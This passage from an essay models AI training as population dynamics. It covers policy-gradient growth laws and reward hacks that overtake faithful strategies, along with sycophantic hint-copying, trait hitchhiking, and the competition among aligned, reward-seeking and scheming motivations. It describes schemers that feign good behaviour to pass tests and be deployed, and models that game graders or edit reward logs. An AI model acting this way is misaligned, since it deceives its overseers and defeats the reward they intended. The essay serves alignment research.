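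Some of the models above pass this test. Varma and colleagues, and Nguyen and Reddy, measured memorisation in separately trained networks and then made predictions about other networks. Ding and colleagues' equations for competing frequencies fail it because the coefficients were fitted to the same run that the equations describe.

However, measuring a circuit in isolation can underestimate its fitness. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning formed sooner alongside a rival strategy than on its own. For circuits with shared parts, a better test would be to estimate fitness from the early steps of some runs with both circuits present, then predict the outcome of other runs.

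### Where new circuits come from

The replicator equation starts from a fixed list of types. In the question-forming networks, that list was incomplete until about step 9,000, and its contents depended on the training data. In one of Qin and colleagues' experiments, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule unless the training data included statements with a clause between the subject and its verb. A model of competition between the two rules could not have predicted this, because both rules would have been present in it from the start. The problem is smaller in modular addition, where random weights already contain some of every frequency.

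*Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November 2026 essay by CarolusRenniusVitellius, gives two accounts of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". CarolusRenniusVitellius set out to make "circuit Darwinism" precise by working out how to distinguish one circuit from another, but came to see this supposed detail as the main problem.

Neuroscientists had a similar dispute in the 1980s. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Gerald Edelman proposed that the brain learns by selection among groups of neurons, strengthening those that respond well. Francis Crick saw no worthwhile analogy with natural selection and suggested calling the process "group formation". He accepted selection among connections as a legitimate idea, but said it would describe almost every theory of neural networks. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy was sound.

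Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "selection". In the broad sense, which comes from George Price, selection occurs whenever the amounts of different things change in a way that depends on their properties. The Price equation splits the change in the average of a trait z into two terms:

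w̄ Δz̄ = cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ)

Here, unlike elsewhere, wᵢ is the fitness of type i and w̄ is the average fitness. The covariance term is the change that occurs because types with more of the trait grow more. The other term is the change within types. Both circuits and Edelman's groups undergo selection in this sense.

Natural selection in the narrower sense needs units that copy themselves with occasional variation. Neuronal groups don't do this, so Fernando and colleagues call Edelman's theory selectionist but not Darwinian. Circuits don't copy themselves either, but only grow stronger. The replicator equation does not require copying, but sharing an equation is weak evidence that two processes are the same. For example, a standard learning rule for brain connections has the same form as an equation for replicating molecules, but Fernando and colleagues note that the match requires mutation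 rates far higher than those of real molecules.

The Price equation also suggests that a model of fixed types is reasonable when most of the change is in the types' shares rather than within the types. In one of Edelman's simulations, a confused mass of connections turned into distinct groups, and Crick thought this change too extreme to count as selection among groups. In Price's terms, most of the change was within the types. For a training run, the replicator equation should therefore work best after the circuits have formed, when their strengths change much more than their computations do.

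Fernando and colleagues stress that copying with variation makes search powerful. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible proteins of 100 amino acids, far too many to make and test, but in simulations of RNA, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reaches a target in about 100 generations of mutation and selection. Circuits are not copied with variation, but gradient descent can search without copying because the gradient gives every weight a direction in which to move. It can build a circuit that no part of the network contained at the start, and the replicator equation describes only what happens to that circuit afterwards.

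## Strategies competing during reinforcement learning

If one measures strategies by their shares of a network's output, their fitness in reinforcement learning comes from reward rather than from the weights. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. The population is the model's probability distribution over outputs, and a strategy's share is the probability that the model uses it.

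### From reward to the replicator equation

Suppose a model chooses among several strategies for one task. It has a logit θᵢ for each strategy and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula:

πᵢ = e^(θᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ)

Strategy i has average reward Rᵢ, and the model's average reward is R̄ = Σⱼ πⱼRⱼ. The strategy's advantage, Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄, corresponds to excess fitness in the replicator equation.

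A policy gradient method changes the logits in the direction that raises R̄ fastest. Raising θᵢ slightly increases πᵢ by πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) times that amount and lowers every other πⱼ by πᵢπⱼ times that amount. The slope of R̄ along θᵢ is therefore πᵢAᵢ, and gradient flow gives

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢAᵢ

The logarithm of πᵢ is θᵢ minus the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula, which grows at the rate Σⱼ πⱼ · dθⱼ/dt. Subtracting that rate and multiplying by πᵢ gives

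dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (πᵢAᵢ − Σⱼ πⱼ²Aⱼ)

This has the form of the replicator equation, but the fitness of a strategy is its advantage multiplied by its share. The share appears as a factor because the model learns only from the outputs it produces, so a strategy it uses 1% of the time supplies 1% of the training examples.

The natural policy gradient removes this factor. It measures the size of a step with the Fisher information metric described earlier. The matrix of this metric has πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on its diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere, and the natural gradient is the vector that this matrix turns into the ordinary gradient. Multiplying the matrix by the advantages gives πᵢAᵢ − πᵢ Σⱼ πⱼAⱼ. The sum is zero because advantages average to zero, so the result is πᵢAᵢ, the ordinary gradient. The natural gradient is therefore Aᵢ itself, and the probabilities follow

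dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)

which is exactly the replicator equation with reward as fitness.

In 2019, Hennes and colleagues proposed such a correction, called Neural Replicator Dynamics, which applies the advantage directly to the logits, without the factor of πᵢ. They were interested in games between several learning agents, where a strategy that has become rare may suddenly be the best one again. The correction is harder to use in a language model, which has too many possible outputs to estimate an advantage for each. Learning from samples would require dividing each update by the probability of the output, which makes the updates for rare outputs very noisy.

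### How long a rare strategy takes to grow

For two strategies, one with reward 1 and probability p and the other with reward 0, the replicator equation becomes dp/dt = p(1 − p), while the ordinary policy gradient gives dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)².

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, falls in between. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For large groups, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when success is rare, so the division enlarges the update. The growth law is then dp/dt = 2(p(1 − p))^(3/2).

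The table gives the time each rule takes to bring the better strategy to 50%. Time units depend on the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between times in the same column.

| Starting probability | Replicator equation | GRPO, large groups | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.8 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 32 | 506 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 100 | 5,009 |

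If the strategy is a hundred times rarer, the wait increases by a constant amount under the replicator equation, by a factor of about 10 under GRPO, and by a factor of about 100 under the ordinary policy gradient. For small p, the three exponents are 1, 3/2 and 2, which are the same as for circuits with two layers, with four layers, and in the limit of many layers, respectively.

### An early lead between equally good strategies

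For any two strategies, the ordinary policy gradient gives

d/dt log(πᵢ/πⱼ) = πᵢAᵢ − πⱼAⱼ

If two strategies earn the same above-average reward, their advantages are equal, but the more common one still grows relative to the other. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between them would stay the same.

The research group Geodesic examined this effect in a 2026 toy model with two equally rewarded strategies and a third that earns less. It proved that under the exact gradient, the ratio of the more common good strategy to the less common one rises for as long as the model still sometimes uses the worse strategy, because the good strategies earn more than the average only during that time. If the two good strategies start out equally common, they stay equally common.

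This case has an exact solution if the two good strategies always succeed and the third always fails. Let m be the model's overall success rate, and let d be the gap between the two good strategies' shares of the successes. Dividing the equation for d by the one for m removes time, and the result is that d³/(1 − d²)² stays proportional to m/(1 − m). For a model that starts with 10% successes, split 60:40, this gives:

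| Success rate | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's share of the successes | 60% | 69% | 82% | 92% | 97% |

Much of the change comes late in training. Going from 90% to 99% success more than halves the other strategy's share of the successes, though the improvement looks small on a graph of reward.

The two strategies can differ in any way that does not affect the grade. Geodesic's example is a model that completes coding tasks while feeling either happy or distressed. If the reward depends only on the code, whichever state is more common at the start will spread. The same equations apply when the strategies differ in the model's motives, and Geodesic also simulated competition between aligned and misaligned patterns of reasoning.

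There is similar evidence from language models. In *Echo Chamber*, published in 2025, Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical texts and then applied reinforcement learning. With several reinforcement learning methods, the models converged on one dominant style of output from their earlier training. But models of different sizes settled on different styles after training on the same mixture, so frequency in the training text can't be the only factor. A style may also win because a model of that size gets more answers right with it. This is ordinary selection by reward, and it doesn't require the style to be more common at the start.

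### A better strategy that starts out rare

Competition is more worrying when the rare strategy earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks properly, but can also use a hack that gets full reward every time without doing the task. If full reward is 1 and failure gets 0, the faithful strategy averages 0.8 and the hack averages 1. The hack wins when the two strategies start out equally likely, but the model may learn the faithful strategy first if the hack starts out rarer.

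From the equation for log(πᵢ/πⱼ), the faithful strategy gains on the hack as long as

π_F/π_H > (1 − R̄)/(0.8 − R̄)

where F is the faithful strategy and H the hack. Early in training, when R̄ is near zero, the faithful strategy only has to be 1.25 times as common. The bar rises to 2 when R̄ reaches 0.6 and to 6 at 0.76. Once the average reward is 0.8 or more, the faithful strategy is no better than average, and the hack gains from then on, however rare it is.

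Suppose a model starts with 90% failures, 8% faithful attempts and 2% hacks. In a numerical solution of the equations, the faithful strategy's lead over the hack grows from 4:1 to about 36:1. Around time 75, the model is faithful 96% of the time and hacks less than 3% of the time, so training would look successful if it stopped there. The hack overtakes at about time 250, roughly 26 times as long as the model took to reduce its failure rate to 50%. Under the replicator equation with the same starting shares, that ratio is only 2.7.

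A rare hack with a higher reward can displace a common faithful strategy, because a policy gradient measures reward relative to the average. Once the faithful strategy dominates, the average is close to its own reward, so its advantage is close to zero and it does little to slow the hack's growth. This differs from the "survival of the first" found among self-copying molecules, in which a better but rare type can't displace a common one, even though the exponent of 2 in the growth law suggests the same result. With failures gone and the hack at a small share ε, the ratio of hack to faithful grows at a rate of about 0.4ε, which is slow but never negative. A hack at 0.1% takes about 2,500 units of time to reach 50%.

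Geodesic points to a proof by Barzdukas and colleagues that, in this model, the exact gradient always eventually reaches the strategy with the highest reward. A favourable start therefore delays the hack's takeover but does not prevent it. The delay matters in practice because real training stops at some point, and whether it stops before the takeover depends on the initial probability of the hack and the number of training steps. Geodesic leaves open whether a model with a different link between its weights and its probabilities could settle permanently on a strategy with lower reward.

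### Luck in the first few samples

Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers. With the exact gradient, two equally rewarded strategies that start out equally likely would stay equally likely. When Geodesic simulated training with sampled answers, the runs ended with very different mixtures of the two. If one strategy happens to appear more often in the first few batches, its probability rises, so it appears more often in later batches too. Smaller batches and higher learning rates make the final mixtures vary more between runs.

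The same thing happened with the faithful strategy and the hack. From some starting points, the exact gradient led to the faithful strategy within the allotted steps, but some sampled runs drew the hack early and learned it instead. For developers to be confident that a model will learn the faithful strategy, its initial probability of hacking therefore has to be lower than the exact equations imply.

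Sampling can also protect the faithful strategy for a while. If 3% of answers use the hack, 78% of groups of eight contain no hack, and those groups provide no training signal about its reward. If 0.1% of answers use it, 99% of groups contain none. Because of this randomness, a forecast for a single run can only give probabilities, even if every reward and starting share is known.

### From strategies to traits

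Researchers can rarely list a language model's strategies, but they can measure its traits. A trait is any property of the model's outputs or internal activity whose frequency they can track through training, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. The Price equation, described earlier, applies to traits and does not require a list of strategies.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it for a training step as follows. Let P be the probability of a particular prompt and output before the step, and P′ its probability afterwards. The ratio ω = P′/P records how much the step reweights that pair. Let s be the trait score of the pair, with Δs any change in that score during the step, and let T be the average score. Then

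ΔT = E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

where E is an average over outputs from the model before the step. The new probabilities add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1, and E[ωs] − E[s] is then the covariance of ω and s. This leaves

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when the step makes outputs with more of the trait more likely. The last term is the transmission term. It is zero for a trait measured from the text alone, because the same text always gets the same score. It can be nonzero for an internal trait, because training may change how the model represents a concept.

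For a small step of the natural policy gradient, ω − 1 is proportional to the advantage, so a trait defined on the text changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward. With the ordinary policy gradient, the rate is the trait's covariance with πA, so a trait can spread even if it is uncorrelated with reward. Suppose half of a model's successes and half of its failures are in a formal style. If the formal successes all use one wording, which has a probability of 5%, and the informal successes are spread over fifty wordings with a probability of 0.1% each, the formal wording gets an update fifty times as large as each informal one. This holds for a model with a separate logit for every output. In a real network, training on one informal answer would probably make the others more likely too.

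Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but selection changes its level anyway. They compare this to the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev's experiment, in which silver foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations. Their definition covers any untargeted trait with nonzero cumulative covariance. Nearly every trait meets that condition, so the size of the effect on a trait matters more than whether it counts as a hitchhiker.

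### Tracking traits through training

Soubki and colleagues began with an artificial model that had 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and trained it for 2,000 steps. Every answer had a hidden quality, which determined its chance of reward, and a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, although the reward rule was the same in every case. Adding up the covariances reproduced the trait's path exactly. This was guaranteed because the equation is an identity and the researchers could count all 8,192 prompt-answer pairs.

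A language model has too many possible outputs to calculate the covariance exactly, so it was estimated from samples. In the artificial model, where the estimates could be checked, the final error was at most 0.0052 with 64 or more samples per step, and up to 0.0244 with fewer.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic with four options. In all but one set of runs, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B". The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

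The sycophancy measure uses 512 test questions, each with two different wrong hints. It compares how often the model chooses a particular wrong answer when the hint suggests that answer and when the hint suggests another. It is 1 if the model copies every hint and 0 if hints make no difference. At the end of training, it was close to zero in the runs with no hints or with hints that were right at most 25% of the time. With more accurate hints, some models learned to follow almost every wrong hint: one of three at 50% accuracy, and two of three at both 75% and 90%. The average estimate from the Price equation was within 0.016 of the measured change in every condition.

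The split between runs is perhaps more informative than the close match. A model that copies every hint is right half of the time in the 50% condition, whereas the models trained without hints got 99% of the test questions right. Copying is therefore the worse strategy, but it works before the model has learned arithmetic. It does better than guessing only when hints are right more than 25% of the time, which fits the results. Some runs ended with copying and others under the same condition did not, as Geodesic's model predicts when sampling noise determines which strategy leads early. Three runs per condition are too few to establish this, and longer training might have favoured arithmetic.

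Copying hints is also an odd example of a hitchhiker, because copying a hint that is usually right earns reward, whereas the foxes' ears did nothing to make them tame. Like the hack, it is a rival strategy for getting the answer, and a developer could have predicted its spread from its reward alone.

Their test of internal traits is closer to true hitchhiking. They trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, and tracked features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components. Before training, they picked 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features: five that were most active in correct answers, five most active in wrong ones, and five unrelated to correctness. They read these features at one layer and trained only the layers after it, so the same text always produced the same feature values and the transmission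 term was zero.

Over 20 updates, the features linked to correct answers generally became more active and those linked to wrong answers less active, while the unrelated features stayed near their starting levels overall. The Price estimates of the change at each update had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes and a regression slope of 1.02.

Most of the movement was over after three to five updates, although the model kept getting better at the problems, possibly because the chosen features partly reflected formatting. The grader scored the last answer in the text, so a model that solved the problem and then invented and answered another could get no reward. A model can learn to stop after the first answer in a few updates, long before it stops improving at arithmetic. This explanation is a guess, since Soubki and colleagues did not interpret the features.

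### Explaining and forecasting the change

Despite the close match between estimate and measurement, the Price equation can't predict training by itself, because computing ω requires the model from after the update. The equation would hold just as well if the updates were random. Soubki and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that a forecast would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits change from step to step. The closest their experiments came to a forecast was that a feature's correlation with reward before training generally indicated the direction in which the feature later moved, though not how far.

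One proposed method subtracts a penalty from the reward for outputs that show an unwanted trait. In the Price equation, this lowers the covariance between reweighting and the trait score. But if the score misses some outputs that have the trait, they avoid the penalty and gain an advantage over those it detects.

A trait can also change on prompts that never appear in training. In both language model experiments, the test questions were separate from the training questions, so every change that Soubki and colleagues measured had spread from one to the other through shared weights. The selection term records this change but gives no indication of which training outputs caused it. For a small step of plain gradient descent, one can expand ω to first order and get

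ΔT ≈ (η/N) Σⱼ AⱼKⱼ

where the sum runs over the N sampled outputs in the training batch, Aⱼ is the advantage of output j and η is the learning rate. The coupling Kⱼ measures how far the average trait level rises when training makes output j more likely. It is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights, those of the output's log-probability and of T. An output can raise a trait that it doesn't show itself, if it uses weights that also promote the trait elsewhere. With the Adam optimiser, the metric M from Frank's law would come between the two gradients.

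Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed it and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. They separate the pressures because two models may become equally deceptive for different reasons, and a developer who knows which pressure is responsible can change that part of the training instead of penalising the deception. Apollo Research also sees such measurements as a way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative, such as the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

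## What population models predict about aligned and misaligned solutions

If an aligned and a misaligned motivation lead a model to the same actions throughout training, they receive the same reward, and under the replicator equation the ratio between their shares never changes. Which one prevails must depend on something other than reward, such as how common each was at the start, how quickly the model gets better at acting on it, or how much weight its circuits need for the same output.

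### Three kinds of cognition

Geodesic simulated the simplest case, in which a model acts on one of three patterns of cognition. Ineffective cognition usually fails at the task. Aligned cognition usually succeeds, both in training and elsewhere. Misaligned cognition does exactly as well in training but usually fails elsewhere. The fitness of pattern k is the average reward of the actions it leads to:

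Rₖ = Σₐ P(a | k) · r(a)

Here P(a | k) is the probability that pattern k leads to action a in training, and r(a) is the reward for that action. The formula does not depend on what a pattern would do outside training, so the patterns compete exactly as the equally rewarded strategies did above.

Geodesic varied only the initial split between aligned and misaligned cognition. The runs were indistinguishable in training, but only the one that started with more aligned than misaligned cognition did well outside training.

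Under the exact solution given earlier for two equally good strategies, such runs can end up far apart. Suppose aligned and misaligned cognition both always succeed in training, but outside it aligned cognition always succeeds and misaligned cognition always fails. A model starts with a 10% success rate in training, split 60:40 between the two. Outside training, it succeeds 6% of the time if aligned cognition has the larger share and 4% if misaligned cognition does. By the time it reaches 99% success in training, those figures are 91% and 8%. The two reward curves are identical because swapping the labels doesn't affect reward. A run that starts evenly split learns about 1% more slowly at first, so the reward curve could in principle give some indication of how uneven the split is, but not of which motivation has the larger share.

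In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models in which training on one kind of prompt reduced accuracy on another kind to zero. More training does not fix this under the ordinary policy gradient, because it makes the rarer of two equally rewarded motivations even rarer.

Exact equality is an idealisation, though. The convergence proof mentioned earlier shows that any difference in reward, however small, decides the outcome if training goes on long enough.

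### Which motivations earn the most reward

The behavioral selection model, from December 2025, is an attempt to work out which motivations have the highest fitness. A motivation here is, loosely, a computation in the network that favours actions predicted to lead to some outcome. A motivation gains influence if the actions it favours cause training to strengthen it.

Take a model that learns to write code, and whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that rates the answer. The behavioral selection model represents this as a causal graph. Arrows run from the model's actions to the passed tests and the rating, from those to reward, and from reward to influence over what the model does after training. A last arrow runs from that influence to its consequences, such as long-term power. Three quite different kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward:

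- A reward-seeker aims at the reward itself, or at something very close to it in the graph.
- A schemer aims at something further down the graph, such as long-term power. It pursues reward in training because it needs to keep its influence to get what it wants later.
- A mixture of context-bound drives aims at things further up, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the rater in conversations. With the right balance between the drives, it chooses the same actions as the other two.

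Position in the graph doesn't always determine fitness. A model whose goal is a high number in the log file of its rewards is fit if passing the tests is the easiest way to get one, but not if it can edit the file without changing the reward that training uses.

If some of the tests are wrong, models with any of the three kinds of motivation would write code to satisfy the wrong tests. A model motivated to do what its developers intended would not, and would get slightly less reward. Suppose the difference is 2% of the maximum reward, and reward-seeking starts with a share of 0.01%. By the times given earlier for a rare strategy, reward-seeking would take 460 units of time to overtake the intended motivation under the replicator equation and about 250,000 under the ordinary policy gradient. These times are about 200 and 38,000 times as long, respectively, as the same rules take to bring a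 strategy from 10% to 50% when it always succeeds and the alternative always fails. The growth law could therefore determine whether a small flaw in the reward affects which motivation becomes most common.

Selection by reward can't distinguish between the three kinds of motivation, so the behavioral selection model relies on priors to do so. Priors are reasons to expect one motivation over another before considering reward, such as what the network learned from text before reinforcement learning. In a population model, most priors are claims about each motivation's starting share. Some apparent priors are actually differences in fitness. For example, if training penalises long answers, a motivation that needs more reasoning receives less reward.

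Developers also select among finished models, which changes what counts as fit. They might credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful, then retrain or discard it if it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer has a reason to refuse because it wants to be deployed. This kind of test can therefore favour both aligned models and competent schemers. However, a schemer that can't reliably tell a test from a real opportunity will sometimes reveal its misalignment, making it less fit than the graph suggests.

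According to a later clarification, the model leaves out an advanced system's own reflection on what it wants, which may be the main cause of its motivations. The model also leaves out cultural processes, in which AI systems could influence one another through shared memory and communication after deployment. Both could change motivations after training has selected them. The original argument also excludes strong dependence on the order of events. For example, an AI system that receives a few early penalties for a crude hack may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. This resembles the sampling effects in reinforcement learning described above.

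### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

The behavioral selection model suggests one way to break the tie. A model may have no specific drive that fits a new kind of task, but wanting reward still applies. *Physics of RL* expresses this intuition in equations. It counts a model as a reward-seeker if, across many environments, the model habitually reasons about wanting reward and acts on that reasoning. An environment is a type of training task with its own way of assigning reward.

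In a single environment, the average reward is

R = p · s + (1 − p) · l

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of all other attempts. *Physics of RL* calls s the reward-seeking skill and l the local skill. Each of the three is an S-shaped function of an underlying number that can take any value: z for p, x for s and y for l. If these follow the ordinary policy gradient, then

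dz/dt = p(1 − p)(s − l)

dx/dt = αₛ · p · s(1 − s)

dy/dt = αₗ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The learnabilities αₛ and αₗ set how fast each skill improves compared with the habit of reward-seeking. The factors p and 1 − p appear because a model improves at what it practises. While reward-seeking is rare, s hardly changes and l rises steadily.

Reward-seeking can win in two ways. It may start with higher skill (s > l) and become common before the local skill catches up. Or it may start with no skill advantage but much higher learnability, so that the few attempts that use it improve quickly.

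Adding environments makes reward-seeking grow faster if the habit transfers between them. Suppose there are N similar environments, and practice in each one strengthens the habit in every other by a fraction c of its effect in its own environment. The right-hand side of the equation for z is then multiplied by 1 + c(N − 1). If local skills don't transfer, the equation for y stays the same, so the habit has the same amount of time to grow before the local skill catches up.

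Suppose s starts at 0.8 and l at 0.2, both learnabilities are 1, c is one half, and the reward-seeking skill doesn't transfer. The table shows roughly how many environments reward-seeking needs in order to win. In the last column, the habit follows the replicator equation, which removes the factor p(1 − p) from the equation for z.

| Starting share of reward-seeking | Ordinary policy gradient | Replicator equation |
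|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 510 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 5,100 | 4 |

Under the ordinary policy gradient, making reward-seeking ten times rarer raises the threshold about tenfold. This agrees with the simulations in *Physics of RL*, where the threshold plotted against the starting share was close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. Under the replicator equation, the threshold barely changes. The prediction that variety favours reward-seeking holds under both growth laws, but whether a developer could prevent reward-seeking by making it rare at the start depends on which law applies. Nobody has established this for large training runs.

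*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. Reward-seeking again increased with variety, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. In the version with identical environments, if the habit and both skills transferred equally, the number of environments would not matter, because every equation would speed up by the same factor. Variation probably helps reward-seeking because a larger set is more likely to include a few environments where it starts out common, and it can spread from there. The thresholds in these simulations mean little, because the distances between environments were rescaled to keep the numbers manageable.

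Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition leads to the same prediction, that more varied training at fixed compute favours strategies that work across environments. This support is not entirely independent, because the decomposition's first author, Teun van der Weij, commented on drafts of *Physics of RL*.

The toy model depends on several assumptions that *Physics of RL* describes as unrealistic:

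- Every attempt either is or isn't reward-seeking, with nothing in between.
- Getting better at a task without reward-seeking doesn't help with the same task when the model does seek reward.
- Effects from different environments simply add up.
- Training covers all environments at once, although *Physics of RL* reports that a curriculum of increasing difficulty gives similar results.

Dropping the second assumption would probably favour reward-seeking. A model that reasons about its grader still needs to know how to write code, so its reward-seeking attempts should improve as it gets better at coding.

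One commenter objected that the model puts no penalty on skills. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, a network might do better to improve the local skill than to use capacity on both. But if reward-seeking generalises well, it could replace many separate skills while using less capacity, and should then win from any starting share. The same question about efficiency arises in grokking, but efficiency has no effect in the toy model, which has no weight decay or capacity limit.

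The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between environments and isn't reward-seeking. The equations aren't specific to reward-seeking, so they apply equally to careful planning or to a habit of working out what the user wants. If such a habit earned as much reward as reward-seeking and transferred equally well, a greater variety of environments would favour both. Variety counts against aligned solutions only where the reward is flawed in many environments, or where reasoning about the grader predicts reward better than reasoning about the user.

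A win for reward-seeking also doesn't determine how the model behaves outside training. In a reply to another comment, *Physics of RL* says that a reward-seeker could behave badly there, or it could behave perfectly well, for instance by asking what a good grader would reward in the new situation.

### The head start from pretraining

The strongest reason to expect aligned solutions to win is that they may start out far more common. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text. These include real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, the character users talk to.

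On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Suppose a malicious programmer would insert an unrequested security hole half of the time, and a competent and honest one 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of unrequested insecure code multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than honest by 50. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters might comply 90% of the time, so the odds would not change. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and why inoculation prompting, which rewords the prompts to request such code, prevents it.

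Inoculation prompting may also help by removing the fitness advantage of motivations that lead a model to hack without permission. If the prompt allows a hack, a model that follows instructions can use it and collect the full reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that inoculation prompting can bring aligned motivations close to maximal fitness. It also treats reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations with maximal fitness, so predicting that one of them will become dominant doesn't mean predicting reward-seeking in particular.

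Pretraining gives a head start to characters that are common in its text, including some that behave badly. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. They consider it extremely implausible that later training had rewarded this goal. They therefore recommend adding more examples of good AI characters to the training text, which amounts to raising the starting share of aligned solutions.

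Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The underlying network might have its own aims and merely play the Assistant, in which case we could learn little about what drives the system from the starting shares of characters.

As with the rare hack described earlier, a solution with a head start eventually loses to a better-rewarded alternative, unless the model never tries that alternative. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* emphasises that training can reward or penalise only the motivations that the model explores.

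### Arguments about scheming

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith collected the main arguments for and against expecting schemers, and put the chance that standard training methods would produce one at about 25%. Most of the arguments are about starting shares or fitness, though Carlsmith doesn't use these terms.

The counting argument is that a great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to perform well in training, while relatively few motivations are ones the developers intended. So if training selects roughly at random among motivations that lead to good performance, the result will probably be a schemer. This is a claim about the combined starting share of all schemers.

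Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that, by the same reasoning, neural networks couldn't generalise. Far more functions fit the training data but fail on new data than succeed on both, yet trained networks often do well on new data. In the earlier example with ten open answers, 1,023 of the 1,024 functions that fit were wrong. The reply is convincing against counting goals as if each were equally likely. It doesn't rule out a version that counts the weight settings behind each motivation, but nobody has measured how many weight settings produce schemers.

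Even when the starting shares are known, the counting argument also assumes that training preserves the relative shares of the types that succeed. Suppose aligned cognition starts at 1%, a thousand scheming goals start at 0.009% each, and the remaining 90% of attempts fail. Schemers account for 90% of the successes. Under the replicator equation they keep that share, because splitting a type into many equal parts makes no difference. Under the ordinary policy gradient, each goal is reinforced only by its own successes, so aligned cognition, which starts out more common than any single scheming goal, gains on all of them. By the time 99% of attempts succeed, its share of the successes has risen from 10% to 23%, and by 99.9% it has reached 35%.

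This calculation treats the thousand goals as separate. If they all use the same circuits for reasoning about training, then practising one strengthens the others. They would behave more like a single type with a 9% share, which would increase its lead over aligned cognition. The counting argument is therefore strongest if schemers differ in little besides their final goal.

The simplicity argument is that a schemer's goal can be very simple, since almost any long-term goal will do, whereas the intended goal may be complicated. The simpler goal could have a larger starting share, because more weight settings produce it, or be more efficient under weight decay. Carlsmith doubted that the difference would be large, because a network that already has concepts for both goals needs only to point to one of them.

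Schemers are slower than aligned models because a schemer has to work out that doing well now serves its later goal, while an aligned model can go straight to the task. If training penalises long reasoning or limits the computation available for each answer, this extra step lowers the schemer's fitness. Otherwise, it may lower the schemer's efficiency. A schemer also needs circuits for recognising when to stop cooperating. If that occasion never arises in training, nothing counteracts the decay of those circuits' weights, and the schemer may gradually turn into a plain reward-seeker.

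Geodesic suggests another disadvantage for schemers. A schemer that sometimes defects during training explains the model's good behaviour slightly less well than an honest motivation does, so training may shift influence towards the honest motivation even if it starts much rarer. If defections reduce the reward by 1%, an honest motivation with a starting share of 1% would overtake the schemer after about 460 units of time under the replicator equation and 5,400 under the ordinary policy gradient. A schemer that never defects in training would lose no reward, so the outcome would again depend on the starting shares.

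## What experiments show about which solution training favours

A population model takes each motivation's starting share and fitness as inputs, but nobody can measure these directly in a language model. Researchers have instead trained intended and unintended solutions separately and compared them, or changed one quantity and checked whether the outcome changed. No experiment has measured all the quantities in the same network.

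### A narrow and a general way to give bad advice

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a chat model to behave badly in general after further training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code. At least two solutions fit such training data. If every example is bad medical advice, the model can learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or bad answers to everything. Models usually learn the general solution, even though the narrow one changes only the behaviour shown in the examples.

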